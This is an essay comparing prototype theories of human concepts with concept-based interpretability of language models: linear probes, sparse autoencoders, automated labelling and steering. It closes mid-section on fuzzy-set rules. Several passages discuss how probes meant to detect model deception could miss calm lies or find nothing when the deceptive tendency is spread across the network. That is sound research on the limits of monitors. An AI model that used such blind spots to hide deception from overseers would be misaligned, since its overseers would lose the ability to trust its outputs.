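# What the failures of prototype theories of human concepts predict for concept-based interpretability

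## What is a prototype, and what does it mean to read a model's unit as a concept?

Prototype theory is a family of theories in psychology and philosophy about what a concept is. On these theories, a person's concept of a bird is a summary of what birds are typically like (they have feathers, they fly, they sing), and a thing counts as a bird if it matches the summary closely enough. In concept-based interpretability, a much younger field, researchers look inside a language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots, for parts whose activity stands for something a person could name, such as legal language or deception. Both fields treat sorting things into kinds as measuring how strongly a case matches something stored. Prototype theory has had some fifty years of criticism, much of it serious, and we can use that criticism to make fairly definite predictions about where concept-based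 interpretability should go wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), it is relatively uncontroversial that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts. We use concepts to sort things, for example into birds and everything else, and we combine them into more complex concepts, as "black" and "cat" combine into "black cat". The disputes begin with what a concept consists of.

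### Definitions and their decline

For most of the history of philosophy, the standard view was that concepts are definitions. On this classical theory, the concept of a bachelor consists of simpler concepts (adult, male, not married) that are each necessary and together sufficient for being a bachelor. Much of the theory's appeal was that this one structure could explain several things. A child learns the concept by combining its parts, and an adult applies it by checking whether each part fits the case. The concept refers to everything that all the parts fit. "Smith is a bachelor" implies "Smith is a man" because the definition includes being adult and male. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, trace the theory back to Plato and date the first serious challenges to the 1950s in philosophy and the 1970s in psychology.

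Philosophers objected that such definitions could hardly ever be found. Ludwig Wittgenstein considered possible definitions of "game" and found a counterexample to each. The card game patience involves no competition, and someone who throws a ball against a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Jerry Fodor did the same for the verb "to paint". Covering a surface with paint is not enough, because an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders without painting them. Requiring that a person do the covering is not enough either, since someone who kicks a bucket of paint over his new shoes has not painted them. Even requiring an intention to cover the surface fails, because Michelangelo meant to cover the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he painted a picture on it rather than painting the ceiling itself. Laurence and Margolis suspect that some of these verdicts reflect what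 it would be odd to say rather than what would be false. Still, people have produced few definitions that withstand such counterexamples.

Psychologists could not find evidence that the mind uses definitions. Walter Kintsch had people listen to sentences and signal as fast as they could when they heard a particular speech sound. The sound came shortly after "convinced" in one sentence and shortly after "believed" in its partner. If "convince" means "cause to believe", its concept contains the concept of believing, so it should take more effort to process and delay the response, as rare words do in the same task. The response times did not differ. A defender of the classical theory can reply that the mind stores a definition as a single chunk, or that the link between the two words is only a readiness to infer one from the other. Laurence and Margolis discuss six objections to the theory and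 allow the classical theorist some answer to several of them. The objections together persuaded most people to give up the theory, and in psychology the most damaging one concerned examples.

### Typicality and family resemblance

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others, though all members would be equal if membership were a matter of meeting a definition. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured these judgements, known as typicality judgements, in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975). She gave students lists of 50 to 60 items for each of ten everyday categories, such as fruit, birds and furniture, and asked them to rate how well each item fitted their idea of the category, from 1 (best) to 7. Her instructions gave the example that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which one you would rather own. When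 Rosch split her 209 raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. A 7 could mean either a very poor example or no member at all, so the ratings did not separate how typical an item is from whether it belongs to the category, a distinction critics later drew.

*Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* (Uyeda and Mandler, 1980) repeated the exercise with 50 raters for each category. Among its 30 birds, the dove was rated most typical, at 2.04, followed closely by the robin at 2.16; the chicken got 4.32 and the vulture 4.74. The average ratings correlated with Rosch's at 0.93 for fruit but only 0.71 for birds, which suggests that typicality is less fixed than the agreement within one group of students implies.

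The ratings predict a good deal about how people use categories. When asked to answer "true" or "false" as quickly as possible, people confirm that an apple is a fruit faster than that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes with typical members. Rosch adds in *Principles of Categorization* (1978) that typical members come to mind first when people list a category, and that the gap in speed between good and poor examples is far wider in ten-year-olds than in adults. The difference also appears in ordinary speech, where one can call a penguin "technically" a bird but it would be strange to say that of a robin.

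Deciding that a chicken is not a fish takes no longer than deciding that a robin is not a fish, as Laurence and Margolis point out. This counts against one way a classical theorist might explain the delay for untypical members, which is that they have more attributes to check (an attribute is a property that people list for a concept, such as "has wings"). If they did, it should also take longer to decide that a chicken is not a fish.

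Where do the ratings come from? Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, took up a suggestion of Wittgenstein's, that the things under one word may resemble each other in overlapping ways, as members of a family do, without any single thing in common. They gave 400 students the names of objects from six categories, 20 objects to a category, and a minute and a half to write down the attributes of each object. Two judges struck out attributes that were plainly false and filled in ones that the students had missed. Each attribute then received a score from 1 to 20, the number of objects in the category that had it, and each object received the sum of the scores of its own attributes:

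family resemblance of x = n(a₁) + n(a₂) + … + n(aₖ)

Here a₁ to aₖ are the attributes of object x, and n(a) is the number of objects in the category with attribute a. An object scores high if it has the attributes that most objects in the category have. Rosch and Mervis ranked the objects in each category by this sum and by typicality. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

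The lists also supported Wittgenstein's suspicion. In four of the six categories, all 20 objects shared only one attribute, and in the other two they shared none. For fruit, the one shared attribute was "you eat it", which is also true of bread. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people so often insist a category must have a common core because they are thinking of its best examples.

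For everyday categories, these findings are correlational, because researchers can't change which attributes vegetables have. Rosch and Mervis therefore built artificial categories from strings of letters, where they could control which letters overlapped. People learned the strings with high family resemblance sooner, identified them faster afterwards and rated them as more typical. Resemblance to other categories had the opposite effect, so the best examples shared much with their own category and little with its rivals. Cue validity is a standard measure that reflects both, defined as the number of times an attribute occurs with the category divided by the number of times it occurs at all. For birds, feathers have a high cue validity and eyes have a low one.

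### The prototype rule

A prototype, in the sense that matters for comparison with language models, is a weighted summary of the attributes typical of a category's members. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes* (2006), states how such a summary would decide cases. One measures the match between a thing and the prototype, and the thing belongs to the category if the match exceeds some criterion. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

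S(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x), and x is a member if S(x) ≥ θ

Each aᵢ(x) is 1 if x has the attribute and 0 if it lacks it, wᵢ is the weight of that attribute, and θ (theta) is the threshold. Take "bird", with invented weights and a threshold of 10:

| Attribute | Weight | Robin | Penguin | Bat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has feathers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Has wings | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Flies | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
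| Lays eggs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Nests in trees | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sings | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The robin exceeds the threshold by 10 and the penguin by 2, so both count as birds and the robin is more typical. The bat falls below the threshold, so it doesn't count. The rule works without a definition because no single attribute is required. A case whose total is close to θ will be borderline, and people will disagree about it. The weights don't determine where the threshold should be. Raising it to 13 would exclude the penguin, and lowering it to 8 would include the bat.

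Psychiatrists have used a similar rule, in which every symptom has a weight of 1. According to Hampton, the 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual explicitly adopted prototype definitions, under which a patient has a disorder if they have shown at least a minimum number of its listed symptoms for a given period.

Rosch denied that her results amounted to a theory of how the mind represents categories. She called the prototype a "convenient grammatical fiction", shorthand for a pattern of judgements about which examples of a category are better, and she thought that many different mechanisms could produce the pattern. Exemplar theory is one alternative, in which people store the individual instances they have met and compare new cases with those instead of with a summary. The linguist Dirk Geeraerts points out in *Prospects and problems of prototype theory*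 (1989, reprinted 2016) that prototype theorists still broke meanings down into attributes and gave up only the requirement that each attribute be necessary and the whole set sufficient.

### Reading a model's activations

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. For every token it maintains a vector, i.e. a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have studied closely, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this case, and each layer adds something to it:

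xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + (attention output of layer l) + (feed-forward output of layer l)

The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then works on the current token's vector alone. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, an early layer's contribution can still be available to later layers. That makes the residual stream an obvious place to look for what the model has computed about its input. The numbers the model computes along the way, in the stream or inside a layer, are its activations.

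The first candidates for concepts were single neurons. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers in a feed-forward part, and GPT-2 XL has 6,400 of them in each layer. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, explain why neurons proved disappointing. Many are active on several seemingly unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents far more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore turned to directions, which are vectors in the same space as the activations. "Unit" here means anything in a model that someone reads as standing for something, whether a neuron, a direction or one of the latents discussed below.

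A person who already has a concept in mind can search for its direction with a linear probe. Suppose the concept is deception. The researcher collects honest and deceptive texts, runs them through the model, records the activation vector x for each at some layer, and then trains a small classifier on the recordings while leaving the model itself alone:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

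The product w · x multiplies each entry of x by its weight and adds the results, b shifts the total, and σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1, which is read as the probability that the text is deceptive. Training adjusts w and b until the deceptive examples score near 1 and the honest ones near 0. A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Applying a cutoff to the score makes the probe a weighted sum with a threshold, the same form as the prototype rule.

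A cruder method skips the training and subtracts one average from another:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation over the examples that have the property, and μ₋ is the mean over those that lack it. A new activation x gets the score v · x. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, and the deceptive texts average (2, 1) and the honest ones (0, 1). Then v is (2, 0), and a new text at (1.5, 3) scores 3. The point halfway between the two averages scores 2, so the new text lies on the deceptive side. The vector v includes every average difference between the two sets of texts, even those the researcher never thought about. If the deceptive texts are also longer, v may well partly reflect length, and a probe can pick up the same accidental difference.

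Both methods can find only what someone has thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors out of a large dictionary. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation vector has numbers, often tens of thousands. Each entry is a latent, and its activity on an input is

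zᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ an offset, both learned. When the sum comes out negative, the latent is simply off. The network then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are on:

x̂ = b + z₁(x)d₁ + z₂(x)d₂ + … + zₘ(x)dₘ

The vector dᵢ is latent i's direction, and b is a constant. In the basic version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ). The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity and so pushes most latents to zero on any given input. The set of latents that stay active is the input's signature. Researchers hope that each latent will respond to one thing, whereas neurons respond to several. Feldhus and Kopf report that latents often look easier to interpret than neurons, but also cite negative results from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than plain linear probes.

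### Labels

An SAE's latents come without labels, so each one has to be named afterwards. Naming tens of thousands of latents by hand is impractical, so researchers use another language model. The standard procedure comes from Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 set out to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and others have since applied it to latents. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record how active the unit is on each token. They then give the passages on which it is most active to a second model (GPT-4 in the original work) and ask for a short description of what the passages have in common. In an illustration by Feldhus and Kopf, the top passages are about childhood memories, an appreciation of science and the rewards of a career, and the resulting label is "Personal experiences or opinions".

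To check a label, Bills and colleagues gave it to a simulator, a model that had to predict from the label alone how active the unit would be on each token of a text. They scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and real activity. About 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or better. Some of the others surely have no tidy description. Feldhus and Kopf also question the high scores, which may reflect the simulator's ability to guess as much as the quality of the label. They add that labelling models tend to give generic descriptions, and that a different prompt or labelling model can produce a different description of the same unit.

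### Steering

Labels and probe scores are both observations of what goes along with a unit's activity. Steering is an experiment on the unit. While the model is producing text, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream,

x′ = x + αv

and watches how the output changes. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. For a latent, v is its dictionary vector dᵢ. If the label says "formal language" and the model's replies become stiffer as α rises, the label has gained support of a kind that no collection of top passages can give. Feldhus and Kopf see a growing demand for causal tests like this one. A successful test still leaves a gap, because showing that a direction can move the output when someone adds it does not show that the model was relying on it beforehand. Large values of α can also drive activations far from anything the model normally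 computes, and the text may then fall apart for reasons unconnected with the label.

### What a concept reading adds

Feldhus and Kopf use "concept" for a description, in terms people can understand, of some regularity or property that the model represents as a result of its training. This definition covers both words that begin with "anti-" and the names of capital cities. A unit can satisfy it without doing what philosophers expect of a concept, which is to sort cases and combine with other concepts into thoughts. A readout is a statement about what a model represents, based on the activity of its units. For example, "The model is thinking about deceiving the user" is a readout, whereas "The latent labelled 'deception' is active" is only an observation about a number. The readout treats the unit as a concept in the philosophers' sense, one that applies to deception and not merely to what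 deceptive texts are usually like, and that contributes the same thing to every larger thought it is part of.

Psychologists and philosophers have dealt with a similar inference, from a measured match with typical attributes to the possession of a concept, and it raised four problems for prototype theory. First, prototypes do not combine as concepts do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, which has no basis in the prototype of "pet" or of "fish". Second, typicality differs from category membership, since people will rate some odd numbers as better examples than others while agreeing that all of them are odd. Third, typicality judgements shift with context, a difficulty Rosch was already discussing in 1978. Fourth, a stereotype does not settle what a concept refers to. Laurence and Margolis argue that people who thought evil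 spirits caused smallpox were wrong about smallpox, not right about some other disease.

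## Why should problems with a theory of human concepts show up in a language model?

The main reason to expect the four problems in a language model is that prototype theories and the usual readouts of a model's activations use the same rule to determine what falls under a concept. The problems could still be peculiar to people, because the evidence for them comes from questionnaires, reaction times and intuitions about words, which are very different from activations. How much follows from the shared rule depends on what the rest of the model does.

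### The shared rule

Researchers usually count a probe's output as positive when it exceeds 0.5. Since σ(z) exceeds 0.5 exactly when z is above zero,

σ(w · x + b) > 0.5 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > −b

This is the prototype rule with −b as the threshold θ. A latent in a basic SAE follows the same rule, since it is on exactly when e · x exceeds −c. But the prototype rule sums weighted attributes such as "has feathers", while a probe sums the weighted entries of an activation vector, which have no names.

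The cruder method, subtracting one average from another, corresponds to a geometric version of prototype theory. In that version, described by Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, the prototype is the average of the examples a person has met, and a new case goes to the category whose average is nearest. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the two averages. A new case x is nearer to μ₊ if

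‖x − μ₊‖² < ‖x − μ₋‖²

Multiplying out the squares gives

‖x‖² − 2μ₊ · x + ‖μ₊‖² < ‖x‖² − 2μ₋ · x + ‖μ₋‖²

The term ‖x‖² is on both sides and cancels:

−2μ₊ · x + ‖μ₊‖² < −2μ₋ · x + ‖μ₋‖²

Collecting the terms that contain x on the left and dividing by 2 leaves

(μ₊ − μ₋) · x > ½(‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²)

The left side is the score v · x from the difference of means, and the right side is a fixed number, so choosing the nearer prototype is the same as applying a cutoff to a linear score. For the earlier averages of (2, 1) and (0, 1), the cutoff is ½(5 − 1) = 2, which is the score of the point halfway between them.

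Some researchers take their definition of a concept directly from prototype theory. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) follows the theory in defining a concept by a set of features that determine what belongs to it. The researchers wrote definitions of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, had a language model generate sentences with and without each concept, and trained linear probes on the activations of seven models. They count a concept as present when a probe's output is above 0.5, and suggest we might then say the model is "thinking" about it. The probes were mostly accurate, but on these short texts a probe for ambition reached 87% accuracy using only the average of the word vectors, before any computation by the first layer, so much of the information it needed was apparently in the vocabulary typical of sentences that express ambition.

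### What a single boundary cannot represent

Categories that a weighted sum and a threshold can sort without error are called linearly separable. Some simple categories are not. Take answers to a yes-or-no question, and let a₁ be 1 if the speaker believes the answer is yes, and a₂ be 1 if the speaker says yes. The answer is insincere when exactly one of the two is 1, a pattern known as exclusive-or. A weighted sum that picked out the insincere answers would have to meet four conditions:

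| Believes yes (a₁) | Says yes (a₂) | Insincere? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

The first two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is more than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights will work, because neither the belief nor the words count towards insincerity independently of the other.

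If human concepts were additive prototypes, people should find it hard or impossible to learn categories that are not linearly separable, meaning that no weighted sum of features can tell them apart. *Linear separability in classification learning* (Medin and Schwanenflugel, 1981) reports four experiments that found no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint on how people classify. In the last experiment, people sorted photographs of faces that varied in hair colour, hair length and smile. One group learned categories that followed a two-out-of-three rule, which a weighted sum can capture. For the other group, each category contained a pair of faces that were opposite in all three respects. A weighted sum cannot separate these categories, because the scores of two opposite faces always add up to the same total, so one pair cannot both be above the threshold while another pair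 are both below it. The two groups did not differ significantly in their errors.

That experiment provided weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Each group had 16 people, and only 11 of the 32 completed two rounds in a row without a mistake. Levering and colleagues point out that someone using a single attribute would classify two thirds of the non-separable items correctly, which is about how well the people learning those categories did. They repeated the experiment with 270 students, geometric shapes and longer training. The non-separable categories were easier, with 81% correct during learning against 75% for the separable ones.

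Exemplar theory predicts this result. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) proposes a version in which people multiply the matches between a new case and each remembered instance instead of adding them. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, a case that differs from one remembered instance in one respect and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. A case that differs from both in two respects has the same number of mismatches but a total similarity of only 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Close neighbours therefore help a great deal, and the non-separable categories had more of them. Prototypes may matter more outside such experiments. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) reports that they seemed to have a stronger influence when categories were more distinct and had more members. Still, people can learn categories that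 no single prototype of this kind captures.

A linear probe can sometimes separate insincere answers from sincere ones too, because the network can compute an extra number for the probe to include in its sum. One neuron that computes a₃ = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) is active only when the speaker both believes yes and says yes. The sum a₁ + a₂ − 2a₃ is then 1 for every insincere answer and 0 for every sincere one, so a single boundary separates them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that such exclusive-or combinations are often linearly readable in models.

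Marks saw a danger in this for probes. A probe trained to find one property, on texts that all lack a second property, cannot distinguish the first property from the exclusive-or of the two. On texts that have the second property, the first property and the exclusive-or give opposite answers. *Compressed Computation* reports a somewhat reassuring result from a small network. Reading out the exclusive-or took much larger weights than reading out the property itself, so training that penalises large weights would tend to favour the property.

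Whether a linear probe succeeds thus depends on how the model has encoded its input. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A stone is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is black's turn, or if it belongs to the opponent and it is white's turn, so colour has the exclusive-or pattern relative to what the network encodes. The network had the information about colour, and the first probes scored poorly because of the categories the researchers chose.

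Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same limit for basic SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A single latent can separate a concept's cases from the rest only if the convex hulls of the two groups do not overlap. The convex hull of some points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. The four kinds of answer are the corners of a square, with the insincere ones at opposite corners, so the two hulls are diagonals that cross in the middle. Two latents together can separate the insincere answers. If one is on when a₁ + a₂ exceeds 0.5 and the other when it is below 1.5, only insincere answers turn on both. A signature can therefore capture a concept that none of its latents captures alone, though the theorem shows only that suitable latents could exist, and training may not find them.

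### Where the likeness breaks down

Prototype theory was a theory of what a concept is, so its failures counted against it directly. Researchers build a probe after a model has been trained, and the model may never use the direction the probe finds. If a probe for deception is faulty, the model may still have a good concept of deception somewhere else. An accurate probe wouldn't show that the model has the concept either. Laurence and Margolis discuss experiments by Richard Herrnstein in which pigeons learned to sort photographs with trees in them from photographs without, including close-ups of celery stalks, and did much the same for automobiles. Laurence and Margolis doubt that a pigeon has our concept of an automobile, because ours is connected to other concepts, such as that of an artefact, which may have no role in a pigeon's mind. A unit in a model that sorts well may likewise be good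 evidence of a category without being a concept.

The rest of the network may also do the combining. A prototype theorist has to explain how the prototypes of "pet" and "fish" yield an idea of a pet fish. Someone who finds a unit for "fish" can leave that job to the attention and feed-forward parts of later layers. One form it could take is a filler-role representation, in which the vector for a sentence is a sum of parts and each part ties a word to its role:

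h = (dog ⊗ subject) + (bites ⊗ verb) + (man ⊗ object)

The symbol ⊗ stands for an operation that combines the word and the role into a new vector, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" receive different vectors even though they contain the same words. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) shows that linear probes for a sentence's subject, verb and object can be constructed from a representation of this kind. A probe for "dog" as the subject would then read one part of an orderly structure. It might miss "dog" as the object, and we would be wrong to conclude from that that the model cannot combine concepts.

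SAEs also differ from prototypes in that they learn without category labels. People form a prototype of birds from things they take to be birds, whereas an SAE's training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active latents. The concepts it finds depend on its design. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the basic design suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents, suit concepts that lie at different angles and take up the same number of dimensions. Each design missed concepts that did not fit its assumptions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that some other dictionaries treat concepts as points instead of directions, and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of a few stored points. These dictionaries look somewhat more like prototypes,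 but they also learn without labels.

People reintroduce human categories when they name the latents. They usually base a label on the passages where a latent is most active, so the label provides little information about weaker activations. Applying it to every activation assumes that a summary of the best cases covers all of them, which is the same assumption that caused trouble for prototype theory.

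The likeness therefore supports some of the expected problems better than others. A linear score comes in degrees and needs a cutoff, so it can easily reflect how typical something is rather than whether it belongs to the category. A difference of means includes whatever usually accompanies a concept in the training texts, so the likeness also supports the worry about stereotypes. The case for expecting problems with context is weaker because, although a probe's weights are fixed, the activations it reads already reflect the surrounding text. The case is weakest for combining concepts, where the most important computation may happen outside the unit. None of these problems is inevitable. If a model computed a number that was 1 for all birds and 0 for everything else, a linear probe could read it perfectly.

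### Three claims about a unit

Suppose a latent has the label "deception". Someone who reads its activity as deception may be making any of three claims.

- The correlation claim is that the latent tends to be more active on deceptive texts than on honest ones, in some collection of texts.
- The detection claim is that it is on for deceptive texts and off for honest ones wherever the concept applies, including unusual cases and unfamiliar settings. Zhang and colleagues call a similar condition "separation". They use "detection" for something weaker, which allows the latent to be on for other things too.
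- The identity claim is that the latent is the model's concept of deception, which the model uses to sort cases and to build larger thoughts.

A correlation is easy to establish and compatible with many mistakes. Detection has to work even in cases that a random sample rarely contains. The identity claim also concerns the model's own processing, so accurate sorting alone cannot establish it. Nor does it require perfect accuracy, since people who have the concept of gold can mistake pyrite for gold. Even if the identity claim is true, a concept is only part of a thought, which is one reason the philosopher David Chalmers wants interpretability to recover whole propositions.

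The gap between typicality and membership could undermine the detection claim. A latent that responds strongly to typical lies and weakly to unusual ones will still correlate with deception, but there may be no cutoff that classifies both correctly. Shifts with context could also undermine the detection claim if a cutoff chosen on one kind of text fails on another, and the identity claim if the latent contributes something different to the model's processing in each context.

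The failure of prototypes to combine affects only the identity claim, that a unit is the model's concept. A unit could detect fish perfectly without contributing in any orderly way to the model's representation of pet fish. Stereotypes cause the broadest problem because they can undermine both detection and identity. A latent that responds to nervousness and evasive wording will fail as a detector of deception when someone lies calmly. If nobody lies calmly in the available texts, the latent will look like a perfect detector on those texts, but it will still be a mistake to read it as the model's concept of deception.

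### Is there a concept there to find?

Researchers who read latents as concepts often assume that the model stores each of its concepts as a direction. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two versions of this idea in 2024. The weak version is that networks use directions to represent some of the things they compute with, and the strong version is that they represent all of them this way. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak version is good but doubts the strong one. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

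Smith also doubts that people can interpret every direction without knowing how the network uses it. For example, a program may count how many times it has repeated a step. The counter matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input, so nobody could identify it by looking at texts. While studying grammar in a small model, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, though the passages that activated them most suggested something narrower. A label based on those passages would have been misleading about what the latents do.

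His most important argument is that a system can act on something it does not represent anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because of a long search through possible continuations, and the reasons for that choice need not be stored in any one place. A model's tendency to deceive could be spread over many habits in the same way. Searching for a deception latent could then turn up examples of deception, but finding none would be poor evidence that the model is honest.

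Laurence and Margolis offer a more hopeful picture, in which one concept has several kinds of structure. One kind might determine what the concept refers to and how it combines with other concepts. A second might help with another task, such as fast sorting, without being part of the content. A third might be part of the content without affecting reference, as Hilary Putnam suggested for the stereotype of a tiger. A fourth might sustain the concept's connection to the things it refers to, for example by helping a person recognise them. Laurence and Margolis propose that a concept has an atomic core, with no internal parts that fix its reference, to which prototypes and theories are attached. The core combines with other concepts and stays the same while beliefs change. They admit that the core does not explain people's most considered judgements about what belongs to a category, and suggest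 that theoretical beliefs explain those judgements.

If a model's concepts had both a core and a prototype, a probe might well find the prototype and miss the core. The probe could then show all four problems even though the model reasoned competently with the concept. The proposal is therefore a useful warning against inferring too much from a unit's failures. But it could also be used to excuse any failure, unless someone can say what a core would look like in a network and how to test for one.

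The philosopher Edouard Machery argues in *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010) that psychologists should stop looking for a single kind of thing that all concepts are. He argues that people typically have a prototype of dogs, a set of memories of particular dogs and a causal theory about dogs. These contain different kinds of knowledge, and people often use them in different processes. In one study he cites, between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the example, accepted both sentences in pairs such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Machery thinks a theory of tomatoes plausibly leads people to accept one sentence and a prototype leads them to accept the other. Since the three have so little in common, he recommends that psychologists drop the term "concept" and study each separately.

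Machery also objects to the whole comparison with prototype theory. Psychologists use "concept" for the knowledge people draw on when they sort and infer, whereas philosophers use it for whatever makes it possible to think about something. A prototype theory could be right about sorting without explaining what makes thoughts about dogs possible. Applied to models, this would mean that a probe is good evidence about stored information but doesn't support the identity claim. The objection is fair against anyone who takes the four problems as proof that models lack concepts. Readouts are still open to those problems, though, because a statement such as "The model is thinking about deceiving the user" is already a claim about thought, based on stored information.

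Machery's test for whether someone has one concept or two could be useful for studying language models. Someone may expect grandmothers to have grey hair and also know that a grandmother is the mother of a parent. They would still judge a young-looking grandmother to be a grandmother, despite the expectation, so both beliefs can belong to one concept. If two conflicting judgements seem equally authoritative to the person, they come from two concepts. When two probes for the same word disagree, researchers could similarly check whether the model's behaviour consistently follows one of them.

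The mismatch may also come from the label. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and that familiar words hide the difference. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new word, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. They note that researchers have already extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

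Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities are more likely to move further from our concepts, against the objection that models will come to share them as they improve. Their paper assumes that human and machine concepts differ, so it is not evidence that they do, but the Othello network is a small example of such a difference. A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, gives another example: words that seem unrelated to people had similar effects on a model's behaviour. On this view, a latent labelled "deception" that misses half of all lies may be an excellent detector of something we have no word for, but a readout that calls it deception would still be wrong.

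### Four predictions

Lee and colleagues object that the weak version of the linear hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because any example supports it and no failure counts against it. They argue that a claim about a unit is testable only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, a definition of the property and a set of texts. Any test of the predictions below must specify the same details. The predictions are about how well units match their human labels, so a unit that fails to match its label may still track something else precisely.

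The problem of combination predicts that no fixed rule will derive the signature of a phrase from the signatures of its words. This prediction would be supported if the rule that best fit some phrases did badly on new ones, for example if "pet fish" activated latents that the rule could not predict. Evidence against it would be a single rule that predicted the signatures of new phrases about as well as the signature of one paraphrase predicts that of another.

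The prediction about typicality is that a unit's activity will follow how typical a case is, even where that conflicts with membership. A "bird" unit that responded more strongly to bats than to penguins would clearly fit this prediction, because any cutoff that included the penguins would also include the bats. A stronger response to robins than to penguins would not be enough, since people also rate some birds as more typical than others while agreeing that all of them are birds. The prediction would fail if a single cutoff sorted typical and untypical cases equally well.

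A unit's meaning should also change with context. Researchers could test this by keeping the relevant content the same while varying the genre, the language or the surrounding conversation. The prediction would gain support if a cutoff that worked in one setting failed in another, or if adding the unit's direction had a different effect on the output. It would lose support if the cutoff still worked and the steering effect stayed the same.

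Finally, a unit should respond to the stereotype associated with its label, even when the stereotype is a poor guide to whether the concept applies. A deception probe would support this prediction if it gave a high score to an honest but nervous apology and a low score to a calm, plainly worded lie. The best evidence against the prediction would be a probe that scored both correctly, along with many other cases in which the usual signs of deception were missing or misleading.

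## Why can a prototype of "pet fish" not be built from "pet" and "fish"?

A guppy is a poor example of a pet, because people can't stroke it, and a poor example of a fish, because people don't catch it for food, yet it seems an excellent example of a pet fish. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used this case in 1981 to argue that prototypes do not combine as concepts do. Their argument and the long dispute that followed are the basis for the prediction that no fixed rule will derive the signature of a phrase from the signatures of its words. *Typicality and Compositionality* (Hampton and Jönsson, 2012) reports that Gert Storms and colleagues later found that the guppy itself does not show the effect. Plenty of other examples do, and the guppy has remained the standard illustration.

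### Combining the scores

Osherson and Smith tested prototype theory together with fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. Krifka (2001), in *Lexikalische Semantik*, sets out their version. A concept has a domain of objects, a measure of the distance between any two of them, one object that serves as the prototype, and a function c that gives every object its degree of membership. An object nearer to the prototype can never have a lower degree than one further away. Writing c(x, A) for the degree to which x is an A, the usual fuzzy rules for complex concepts are

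c(x, A and B) = min(c(x, A), c(x, B))

c(x, A or B) = max(c(x, A), c(x, B))
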